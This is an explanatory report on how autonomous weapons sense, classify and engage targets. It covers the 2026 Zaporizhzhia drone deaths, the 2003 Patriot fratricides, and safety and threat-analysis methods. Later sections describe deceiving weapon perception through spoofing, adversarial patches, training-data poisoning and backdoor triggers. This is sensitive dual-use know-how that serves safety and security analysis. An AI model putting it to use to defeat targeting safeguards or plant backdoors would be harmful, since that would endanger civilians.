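# Security and safety analysis of how autonomous weapons sense and classify targets

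## How an autonomous weapon senses, classifies and engages a target

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It relies on sensor data, such as camera images, radar echoes or the heat of an engine. Nobody checks the particular target before the weapon strikes it, so the outcome depends on whether the data are reliable and the software interprets them correctly. Either can go wrong by accident, as when software trained on tanks mistakes a tractor for one. An enemy can also cause these errors deliberately, for instance by placing an inflatable tank in a field. Safety analysis is the systematic search for unintended failures and ways to reduce them. Security threat analysis examines what an adversary could want, gain access to and do.

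Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm caused by faults, mistakes and circumstances. Security means protection against people who try to cause harm through a system or stop it working. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to unacceptable harm in some conditions, such as a weapon armed and searching while civilians are in its search area. A threat is a way an adversary could deliberately cause harm through the system, such as a false navigation signal that draws the weapon to the wrong town.

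### Where autonomy begins

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, provided they could continue without further input. The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the 2023 edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

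The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies nearly the same test. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*). According to Outlook India (2026), sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile, a stored description or trained category of the things to attack.

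Neither wording has the force of international law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) found no agreed definition in international forums as of March. States meeting in Geneva agreed on a text in September, but according to the Hindustan Times nobody has published it yet. The American wording may change too, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

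Both definitions depend on who picks the target. A remotely piloted drone meets neither, because a person watches its video and steers it to the target. Nor does a drone whose operator finds a vehicle on the screen and designates it, leaving software to steer for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and the Hindustan Times describes it as routine on both sides in Ukraine. In Ukrainian tests in September, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Software can also do much of the searching without making a weapon autonomous. The maker of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, told The Washington Times (2025) that its system helps with detection and classification but never fires automatically.

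The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the tanks would still count as targets selected by an operator if they did.

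Whether a weapon chooses its own targets depends on what its operators allow as well as what it can do. According to Just Security, the American firm Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. An observer could not tell from the airframe whether a human was making that decision.

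### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. It missed and, according to the Hindustan Times, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

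Almost all public knowledge of the drone's software comes from one investigation, which The New York Times published on 24 August and other outlets have retold. Its sources are Ukrainian military officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. Meduza goes through their evidence in *NYT* (2026). The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Investigators found that the wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and is bought by hobbyists and startups for robotics. Its contents were unencrypted, so specialists could look at the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and at code which they said showed what kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack. These included propane tanks, which were probably the target that day.

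Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A missing antenna proves little about targeting because, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita observes in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a drone flying a pre-programmed route does not need one either. The code distinguishes this case from a simple cruise missile. But the reporters saw and photographed modules from two other drones, which had failed to detonate, and the wreckage of the drone that killed people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, say it ran the same software, and Russia has not confirmed this. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, if the findings hold up. Rzeczpospolita includes that condition, but several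 other outlets omit it. There seems to be good evidence that this type of drone can pick its own targets, but weaker evidence about this flight.

The accounts also differ on what people chose and what the software chose. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators directed the aircraft to a specific petrol station and software picked the target in the final stretch. The International Business Times, in *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, says they sent it only to the station's general vicinity. An OECD incident summary labelled as AI-generated, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), says the system selected the station itself and hit it. The fuller accounts contradict the claim that it hit the station.

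The disagreement affects whether the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. If the operators chose the station as their target and the software only decided which part of it to hit, someone could argue that a person had selected the target and that the drone was semi-autonomous, like a lock-holding drone but with better aim. That argument fails if they chose only a neighbourhood. The code favours the second reading because it reportedly describes a general class of object, which does not count as a human selection under the American directive. Such software would presumably have attacked any propane tank that came into view, whether or not the operators had intended to hit it.

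None of these accounts reports a decoy, false signal or other deception, and the deaths can be explained without one. The Insider says the drone failed to get round a building near the station. On present evidence, the incident is a matter for safety analysis.

### What the sensors measure

Cameras record reflected light. They are cheap, capture fine detail and emit no signal, but they fail in darkness, fog and smoke, and a single camera measures distance poorly. The Zaporizhzhia drone, a type called Molniya, relied on cameras.

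Thermal sensors record heat, so they work at night. A running engine stands out against cold ground, but much less against a sun-baked road. *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Ukrainian general's claim that Russia is testing the MS001, a Shahed attack drone that finds targets by thermal vision without coordinates.

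Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It measures a target's range and speed through cloud and darkness, but usually gives only a crude idea of its shape. The Phalanx gun on US warships uses radar to find and track incoming missiles.

Some weapons use a receiver to home in on transmissions. Israel's Harpy drone has attacked radar emitters this way since the early 1990s, decades before drones used neural networks, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The receiver gives the direction of a signal but no information about who is near the transmitter.

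Unlike all of these, satellite navigation measures the weapon's own position and nothing about the target. Russia's Geran-2 attack drone uses it to fly to coordinates loaded before launch. Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation less reliable, which helps explain a change in newer Geran-2s. UNITED24 Media, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, reports that they carry an Nvidia Jetson computer, which may let them recognise targets and steer where satellite signals fail.

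### From sensor to strike

The perception chain turns sensor measurements into an output the weapon acts on. Engineers divide the chain into stages in different ways, and many neural networks detect and classify in a single pass, but considering the stages separately makes it easier to see where failures occur.

A sensor converts the energy it receives into numbers. A camera, for example, produces a grid of brightness values many times a second. The main concern at this stage is information the sensor fails to record, for instance because of glare or because the object is so far away that it covers only a few pixels, since later stages cannot recover it.

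Detection marks the regions of the grid that seem to hold an object, usually with a box around each. If it misses a person, the rest of the chain misses that person too. It can also mistake a shadow for an object and put a box around it.

Classification gives each box a label and a score. Developers typically train the software on thousands of images of broad categories, such as "military truck" and "person", the examples given by the International Business Times. The software scores how strongly a new image resembles each training category. Even an object unlike anything in the training set gets scores, and one of them may be high. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Rzeczpospolita that the Zaporizhzhia system had learned to follow objects in virtual reality. Simulated training is cheap, but it doesn't show how well the software handles real conditions,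 such as weather or a tank half hidden behind a van.

Tracking software links the labelled boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames, which gives the weapon the object's path and speed. When smoke or a building hides the object, the software predicts where it will reappear. If a different object appears there, the track can switch to it and often keeps the old label, so a civilian van can be labelled as the army truck it passed.

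Fusion combines data from several sensors or compares sensor data with a map. It can go wrong by treating a heat source and a radar echo from two different vehicles as one object. Agreement between sensors is also weaker evidence than it seems if the same conditions mislead both. Investigators' descriptions suggest that the drones at Zaporizhzhia had little data to fuse. They used camera images both to stay on course, by comparing them with stored terrain pictures, and to find the target, so fog or smoke would have degraded both functions.

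The last stage decides whether to engage. It receives a track with its label, score and estimated position, and checks them against conditions that people set in advance: the category must be on the list, the score must be high enough, and the place and time must fall within the permitted limits. If every condition is met, it sends a command to attack. Because it relies entirely on the earlier stages' outputs, it can apply its rules perfectly and still be wrong. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within its limits of time and area either break off or get further input from an operator. A drone built like the one at Zaporizhzhia could only break off, because it had no antenna for contacting an operator.

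Even when the command is correct, the weapon must still carry it out in flight, and by most accounts this attack failed at that stage. The Hindustan Times describes Russia's approach as a narrow classifier, software trained to recognise a single class of object. Software trained only on propane tanks does not distinguish the people sheltering by the wall from the background. No account mentions any function for detecting people, or for calling off the attack if it found them.

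### Two kinds of error

A false engagement happens when the weapon attacks something its users did not intend to attack, and a missed engagement happens when it fails to attack an intended target that is present. A false engagement is close to what the US Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, but the department's term also covers attacks on the right target that cause unacceptable collateral damage.

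The Zaporizhzhia case fits the broader term more easily than the narrower one. From what has been reported, the software may have correctly recognised a propane tank before the drone hit a wall. An "intended" target can also be unlawful. Without any error, the drone would have flown into the propane tanks of a city petrol station. According to Rzeczpospolita, local services told reporters that Russia's tests in the area had aimed at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects.

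When the error does lie in perception, designers can adjust the confidence threshold, which is the score a classification must reach before the weapon may act on it. A low threshold lets the weapon attack tanks that are half hidden or badly lit, but also some tractors. With a higher threshold, the weapon attacks fewer tractors but misses more of those tanks. If the software and the scene stay the same, moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a further change, such as a better classifier, another sensor or a closer look.

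No confidence threshold is safe in itself. A threshold so high that the weapon never fires would prevent false engagements, but the Department of Defense explicitly says that this is not what it means by minimising failure. It wants unintended engagements kept to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives". Commanders and lawyers have to judge how many tanks the weapon may miss to avoid hitting one tractor, and the answer presumably differs between an empty sea and a city street. The confidence score measures resemblance to the training images, and unless someone has tested it against real scenes, a score of 0.9 does not mean that the software is right nine times out of ten. Nobody has published the threshold in the Zaporizhzhia drone, or said whether it had one.

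## What safety analysis asks and what threat analysis asks

Suppose a test against real scenes found that a weapon's classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank once in every thousand sightings. A safety engineer would use that figure to estimate how many tractors the weapon is likely to attack in a year and decide whether that number is acceptable. A security analyst would want to know which feature of the tractor caused the error, because an enemy who found out could add the same feature to other vehicles.

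Safety analysts and threat analysts both want to prevent false and missed engagements, and they often examine the same camera and software. But they need different evidence, and a weapon can easily pass one examination and fail the other.

### Ranking hazards by severity and probability

American military engineers usually start a safety analysis from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. The risk from a hazard combines the severity of the mishap it could cause with the probability of that mishap.

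Analysts give each hazard one of four severity categories. The top one, catastrophic, covers any death, any permanent total disability and any loss of $10 million or more. The bottom one, negligible, covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. The analysts then pick a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix gives the risk level for each combination of severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard is high risk if its probability is frequent, probable or occasional, serious if it is remote, and medium if it is improbable. Its risk can fall below medium only if the hazard is eliminated, and the standard does not let analysts claim elimination on the basis of training or warnings.

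Nearly every false engagement by an autonomous weapon could kill someone, so most of the hazards that matter are classed as catastrophic in severity. Their risk rating then depends almost entirely on the estimated probability of a false engagement. This is a problem because an enemy can change the actual probability.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the standard's definitions cover enemy deception. If a false navigation signal sends a drone to the wrong town and people die, the drone's users did not intend the deaths, but whoever sent the signal intended or at least risked them. The standard seems to cover the case if intent is judged from the users' point of view. But its definitions never mention an adversary, and a probability level such as "will occur several times in the life of an item" suits mechanical wear better than an opponent's actions.

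Where engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, the standard gives an order of preference for reducing it: change the design, add a device that interrupts the mishap, add a warning, and, as a last resort, use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Warnings and procedures depend on people to act on them, so they can protect the crew that loads a drone. But once a drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia is in the air without a radio link, a warning cannot reach anyone, so the safeguards have to be part of the drone's design.

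For software, analysts also grade how much autonomy and authority each function has. Functions with more autonomy or authority, and worse consequences if they fail, need more rigorous analysis and testing. This partly avoids the difficulty of assigning software a failure probability, but it doesn't provide a way to test a trained classifier. According to slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, the standard contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, lists a September 2023 version as the most current.

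### Fault trees and failure modes

A fault tree is one way to estimate the probability used in the matrix. The analyst starts from the bad outcome, such as an attack on a civilian van, and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. Some of these events are enough on their own, while others must occur together.

Take a weapon that attacks only if its camera software and a separate thermal classifier both label an object as an army truck, and suppose that each makes this mistake with one civilian van in a thousand. The chance that both do so is:

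P(both wrong) = P(camera wrong) × P(thermal wrong, given that the camera is wrong)

If the two errors are independent, the second term is also one in a thousand and the answer is one in a million. But the errors may share a cause. For example, a van carrying a heavy load may have both the outline and the hot engine of a truck. If the thermal classifier is wrong in one of every ten cases where the camera is wrong, the answer becomes one in 10,000, a hundred times worse, although neither classifier is less accurate than before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards that they had assumed would fail independently.

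Failure mode analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with a single part. The analyst lists the ways the part can fail and records each failure's cause, its effect on the whole system, and how someone would notice it. A classifier can label a tractor as a tank without breaking the way a motor does when it seizes or overheats, so its failure modes have to be kinds of wrong output: no box around an object that is there, the wrong label, or the right label in the wrong place.

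Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort the causes of such errors into categories that transfer fairly well to weapons. Some errors occur on ordinary data. The best classifier they cite for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored close to 91%, so it got about one image in eleven wrong. Other errors occur when the software encounters a kind of object it has no category for. A driving system with no category for dogs cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road, and a weapon trained only on military vehicles would have the same trouble with a combine harvester. Errors can also come from familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog or a faulty sensor, or in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck. Ferreira and colleagues also list deliberate manipulation, and warn that general-purpose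 monitoring is likely to miss it.

The hardest entry to fill in for a classifier is how anyone would notice the failure. The confidence score is currently too unreliable to serve as an alarm. An alarm for unfamiliar images doesn't solve the problem either, because software can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and get familiar ones wrong, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. When the object belongs to no known category, classifying it again won't help, and the weapon should presumably hold its fire.

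### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

Fault trees and failure mode analysis both look for failures in individual parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that complex systems often cause accidents while every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), by one of her students, sets out the theory. It holds that safety depends on controllers, human or automatic, keeping a process within limits. Each controller acts on its model of what is happening in the process, and accidents most often happen when that model is wrong.

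System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, uses this theory to look for ways accidents could happen. The analysts decide which losses to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback each part returns. They consider four ways each command could be unsafe: a person or machine fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't be given, gives it at the wrong moment, or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command.

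For a drone, the command to attack is unsafe if a bus has pulled up beside the target since the last clear image, and the command to break off is unsafe if it comes too late for the drone to turn. If the accounts of what happened at Zaporizhzhia are right, an analyst could have listed "attack while a building stands between the drone and the target" as an unsafe command without assuming that the camera or the classifier had failed.

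STPA does not produce a frequency, and its results depend on how well the analysts imagine the scenarios. Since the Pentagon's matrix needs a probability, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) proposes an alternative matrix that uses the effectiveness of the safeguards instead. This has some appeal for a weapon whose error rate nobody knows, although someone still has to judge how effective a safeguard will be. STPA-Sec, a variant of STPA, adds attackers to the scenarios.

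### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The official accounts attribute neither loss to enemy deception.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The Patriot computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover many models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew checked the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio signal and waits for a coded reply, but received none. With about one minute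 to decide, the crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

A crew launched the missile, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon here. The British inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but only in the sense that the crew was working apart from its headquarters. The case is still a fair test of safety analysis for autonomous weapons because software classified the target. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

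The two governments explained the loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's IFF transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault and that a working one would have prevented the attack, but it counted the fault as one of eight contributory factors, along with the broad criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British account seems better, because if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, even with a faulty transponder.

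The British findings also include a common-cause failure. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and the crew's check then relied on the same missing reply. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the transponder, and found that some failures of this kind might not show in the cockpit. The airmen could have followed procedures for aircraft without working IFF, but only if they knew about the fault. One hidden fault could thus have defeated the software's classification, the crew's check and the airmen's fallback. A fault tree that treated these safeguards as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of the accident.

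The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Without it, the crew had only a partial picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought poor communications might also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. Those codes could have helped only if the Tornado's fault had not disabled that mode.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had apparently classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the two losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

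Both errors were rare by one measure. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, and put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Multiplying the two counts gives about 2.5 million pairings of a flight with a unit, so two wrongful attacks come to less than one per million. The rate per real encounter must have been higher, because no unit saw every flight. Even at a rate that sounds negligible for one sighting, the errors killed three people in a month. MIL-STD-882E allows for this by defining probability separately for a single item and for a whole fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely, though possible, for one item, but analysts can reasonably expect it to occur somewhere in the fleet.

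The designers had prepared the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects approaching a battery would be hostile. In Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with all nine threatening missiles engaged and none causing damage. The system was set up to avoid missed engagements and did so, but it also made false ones. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would need new displays and training as well as new software.

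### Where an adversary breaks the probabilities

Probabilistic safety analysis rests on three premises: failures are random, they are roughly independent, and they occur in conditions like those in the tests. Engineers know that these are approximations. McCarthy criticises conventional risk assessment for treating the events that start an accident as independent, when the system has often become gradually more dangerous beforehand. The Patriot losses fit the premises of independence and familiar conditions poorly, even though Iraq did nothing to cause them. An adversary can deliberately make all three premises false.

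Randomness matters because a test measures an average error rate, which is the probability that the classifier is wrong about a scene drawn at random from the test's mix of scenes. An adversary instead chooses from the scenes he can create, and needs only one that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that errs on one scene in 10,000 may therefore fail every time if the adversary can find and reproduce that scene. More testing of the same kind doesn't help much, since a million ordinary scenes may include none that an adversary would build.

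Safeguards no longer fail independently when an enemy attacks something they have in common. Suppose a drone has a 5% chance of missing a particular vehicle. If 20 drones fail independently, about one will miss it, and the chance that all 20 do is negligible. But if all 20 run the same software and the enemy finds a paint pattern that hides the vehicle from it, the whole group may miss the vehicle. An enemy can also attack two kinds of sensor at once, for example by putting a heater inside a decoy so that it resembles a real target on both a thermal sensor and a camera.

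An enemy has every reason to avoid conditions familiar to the weapon and fight where it performs badly. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, conclude that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context, which includes the assumed faults and threats. They add that the environments in which autonomous systems work can change abruptly and may contain adversaries. An enemy also repeats what works, so a trick that has fooled one drone will probably become more common, whereas a fault such as a cracked bearing doesn't become more common because it has caused a crash.

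None of this makes probability useless against an adversary. The chance of harm from a particular attack can still be split into two parts:

P(harm) = P(enemy tries it) × P(it works, given that the enemy tries)

Testers can estimate how well an attack works by trying it themselves. The enemy decides how often to use it, and will use it more often if it works well. Fixing one weakness may also lead the enemy to exploit another that nobody has measured.

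An enemy cannot always find and exploit the worst case, because he has limited time, money and skill, and whatever he builds has to work outdoors. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a March 2025 briefing for the US military research agency DARPA, stated that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings (Bastian, 2025). Decoys and jamming have a long record in war, but at that point there was much less evidence that patterns computed to fool a neural network would work in battle.

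### What an enemy wants, can reach and knows

Threat analysts begin with assets, the things that need protection. For an autonomous weapon, these include the civilians and friendly troops it must not hit, the mission, and the weapon itself. They also include information, such as the trained model, the target profile, stored maps and training data. A safety analyst might not list the training data because a leak would not itself injure anyone, but leaked data can show an enemy what the software has learned to look for.

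The next step is to work out what the enemy is trying to achieve. He may want to hide a target, which leads to a missed engagement. He may want to create a false one, so that the weapon attacks a decoy or something else its users would have spared. He may want to redirect the weapon, perhaps towards its own side, or towards civilians in order to discredit its users. He may want to waste it, by making it search until its battery runs out or use an expensive warhead on a plywood decoy. He may also want to learn how the model works, which does no immediate harm but makes all the other aims easier to achieve.

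These aims require different kinds of access. To hide a tank or set up a decoy, an enemy only has to control what is in front of the sensor, which he already does on his own territory. An attacker targeting an office computer, by contrast, usually has to get into a network first. Feeding a false signal to a navigation receiver requires a transmitter within range. Altering the training data requires access to the developers, their suppliers, or the places where they collect images, possibly years before the weapon enters service.

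Adversaries also differ in how much they know about the model. An adversary with black-box access can only observe how the model behaves, while one with white-box access can inspect the model itself. An adversary between these extremes may know which commercial computer or published model the designers started from, and work from a copy of it.

Analysts can then rank threats by what an enemy would need to carry them out and how much damage they would do. A method that needs a can of paint deserves attention before one that needs an agent inside the factory, unless the agent could disable every weapon at once.

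### Eight points of attack

Bastian marks eight points at which an enemy could attack a military AI system. They extend well beyond the perception chain, to data storage and model training. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps to sort them. For classification models, it distinguishes evasion, which alters the input to a finished model; poisoning, which tampers with the training data or the model; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the data or the model. The match is approximate, because NIST's classes concern attacks on models and his briefing covers whole systems.

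| Point of attack in the briefing | Where it takes effect | Nearest NIST class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulate the environment to poison training data | Images collected for training | Poisoning |
| 2. Manipulate the sensors directly | Sensor stage | Evasion, if it causes a wrong output; jamming fits poorly |
| 3. Corrupt the feed from sensor to data | Between the sensor and the stored data | Poisoning, if the data go into training |
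| 4. Enter the database to poison data | Stored training data | Poisoning |
| 5. Manipulate the model directly | Detection and classification | Poisoning |
| 6. Degrade the feed to the model in use | Input to detection | Evasion, loosely; loss of data fits poorly |
| 7. Probe for information about the model or its training data | Observable behaviour of the model | Privacy |
| 8. Add a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | Scene in front of the sensor | Poisoning for the backdoor, evasion for the patch |

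The last entry combines two attacks that look alike on the battlefield. An adversarial patch is a surface pattern computed to make an ordinary model give a wrong output. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone planted in the model earlier, set off by an object or marking called the trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a low error rate on thousands of ordinary tanks and tractors is no evidence that a backdoor is absent.

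Several of these attacks take place before launch, so someone who examines only the finished weapon could miss an attack on the training database, even though it would cause classification errors. The briefing has no separate entry for tracking, fusion or the final decision to engage, but an enemy can still affect them through the earlier stages. If the weapon classifies a decoy as a target, it will track the decoy and attack it if the conditions for time and place are met.

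According to Bastian, most academic work had ignored physically feasible attacks and the full system around the model. Researchers can infer little about a weapon from a model's weakness in the laboratory until they have traced the error through the rest of the system.

### Weapons that fall into enemy hands

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the model private. It can limit how many images each customer submits, watch for suspicious patterns and replace the model overnight. An autonomous weapon has to carry its model because it may lose its radio link. Its users send it over enemy territory, where some units will crash or fail to explode.

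Ukrainian specialists could read the code on an unencrypted onboard computer from the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, which shows how much an opponent can recover. White-box access requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as well as its code. The software cannot classify anything without its weights, so an intact computer from an unexploded drone should contain them.

Learning about a weapon is slow and expensive for an enemy with black-box access. He has to put an object where a drone might pass, wait for one to come, and guess from its behaviour what it recognised. The drone may destroy the object, and if it turns away, he may not know whether the camouflage or the wind was the reason. With a working copy of the model, he can run as many trials as he likes in a laboratory, unseen by the other side. He can also calculate how each small change to an image affects the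 model's score, which is far more efficient than guessing.

One captured unit can expose every other weapon that runs the same model. The loss of a drone is normally minor and expected, but a drone lost intact may lower the performance of the whole fleet. The risk lasts until the users replace the model, and perhaps longer if the new model shares training data with the old one.

Encryption would make an enemy's work harder but cannot remove the problem completely, because the weapon has to decrypt the model to use it and so must hold or receive the key. How long the protection lasts depends on the hardware and on the skill of whoever captures the weapon. For a weapon launched in large numbers, it seems prudent to assume that the enemy will eventually have white-box access to the model, and to treat secrecy as a way to gain time. The enemy would still have to turn what they learn into an object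 or signal that works on a moving weapon in bad weather.

### What each method finds and misses

A threat analyst studying the Patriot might have noticed how much depended on IFF and considered whether Iraq could jam it. The analyst would have had less reason to look for a power fault that the Tornado's crew couldn't see. The safety methods also have gaps, some of which overlap.

| Method | What it finds | What it can miss |
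|---|---|---|
| Severity and probability ranking | Which known hazards need action first | Hazards whose probability an enemy controls |
| Fault tree | Combinations of events that lead to a false engagement | Causes shared by branches that the analyst treated as independent |
| Failure mode analysis | The effect of each kind of classifier error on the weapon | Accidents in which every part works; inputs chosen by an enemy |
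| STPA | Unsafe commands that arise from interactions, delays or a wrong picture of the situation | How often they will occur; attackers, unless the analysts add them |
| Threat analysis | Ways to deceive, redirect, waste or study the weapon, and the access each one needs | Accidental faults that serve no enemy's purpose; methods that nobody has thought of |

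## How sensors and classifiers are deceived

An enemy who wants to protect a tank from an autonomous drone has several options. He can hide the tank under a net or put an inflatable copy in the next field. He can transmit a false navigation signal so that the drone searches the wrong valley. He can cover the tank with a pattern computed to make the drone's software miss it. If he starts early enough, he can also tamper with the images used to train the software to recognise tanks.

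Grouping these methods as "spoofing" obscures the fact that they act on different stages of the perception chain and require different knowledge. Proof that one works is therefore weak evidence about the others.

| Deception | Where it takes effect | What the enemy must know | Hides a target or creates a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and decoys | The scene, before the sensor measures it | What the sensor measures and roughly what the weapon looks for | Camouflage hides a target; a decoy creates one |
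| False signals | The sensor | The type of sensor and the signal it expects | Either; a false navigation signal makes the weapon mistake its own position |
| Adversarial patterns | Detection and classification | Ideally the model itself, though a similar model may be enough | Either |
| Corrupted training data | Detection and classification, through training that took place before launch | How the developers collect, label or store their data | Either |

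### Changing the scene or the signal

Camouflage keeps information from the sensor, as when a net breaks up a tank's outline. With a decoy, the sensor accurately measures an object that isn't a tank, and the classifier may correctly match it to training images of tanks. Neither method requires knowledge of neural networks, and a good net or decoy may also deceive a human pilot. The enemy does need to know which sensor the weapon uses, because an inflatable tank may look real in a camera image but has no hot engine for a thermal sensor to detect.

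Spoofing, in the strict sense, means feeding a sensor a false signal that the system accepts as real. The best-known target is satellite navigation, where a false signal makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) reports that the error reached hundreds of kilometres in one simulation. The weapon's classifier still works after such an attack, so the weapon may correctly recognise an army truck but attack it in a town where the weapon had no permission to fight.

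Much of the research concerns lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. An attacker can send pulses that make the sensor record points in empty space. Modas and colleagues describe an early experiment in which false points made the software detect a vehicle five metres ahead in 75% of attempts, though they do not list it as a physical test. They also describe physical experiments in which researchers blinded a camera with bright light, hiding objects for up to six seconds, but only when the source was between 50 centimetres and two metres from the camera. That laboratory set-up would not work against a drone in flight, though a military laser would presumably reach further.

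Short range and poor aim limit many attacks on sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They found that sound can disturb the motion sensors that keep a drone stable, but only if the source is close to the drone and precisely aligned with it. False satellite signals are often accurate only to within metres, and they have less effect if the vehicle also works out its position in other ways. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false returns harder to produce.

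### Patterns computed against a model

An adversarial pattern exploits the way a trained model turns pixels into scores. The usual definition compares an original input x with an altered one, g(x), and looks at what the classifier f does with each. The alteration is adversarial if

f(g(x)) ≠ f(x), while D(g(x), x) < ε

where D measures how much the input has changed and ε is the limit on that change. In other words, a small change to the input changes the output. Altering a few pixel values can be enough, but an enemy on the ground has no access to the pixels inside the drone's computer. He has to change something in front of the camera, and the change has to survive distance, glare and movement. Researchers therefore print patches that anyone can see but that cover only part of the object or the ground beside it.

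Researchers test adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to deceive a detector, in two ways. In a digital test, they paste the pattern into stored images and run the detector on the result. In a physical test, they print the pattern, place it on or near a real object and record it with a real sensor. A pattern that deceives the detector in one test can fail in the other.

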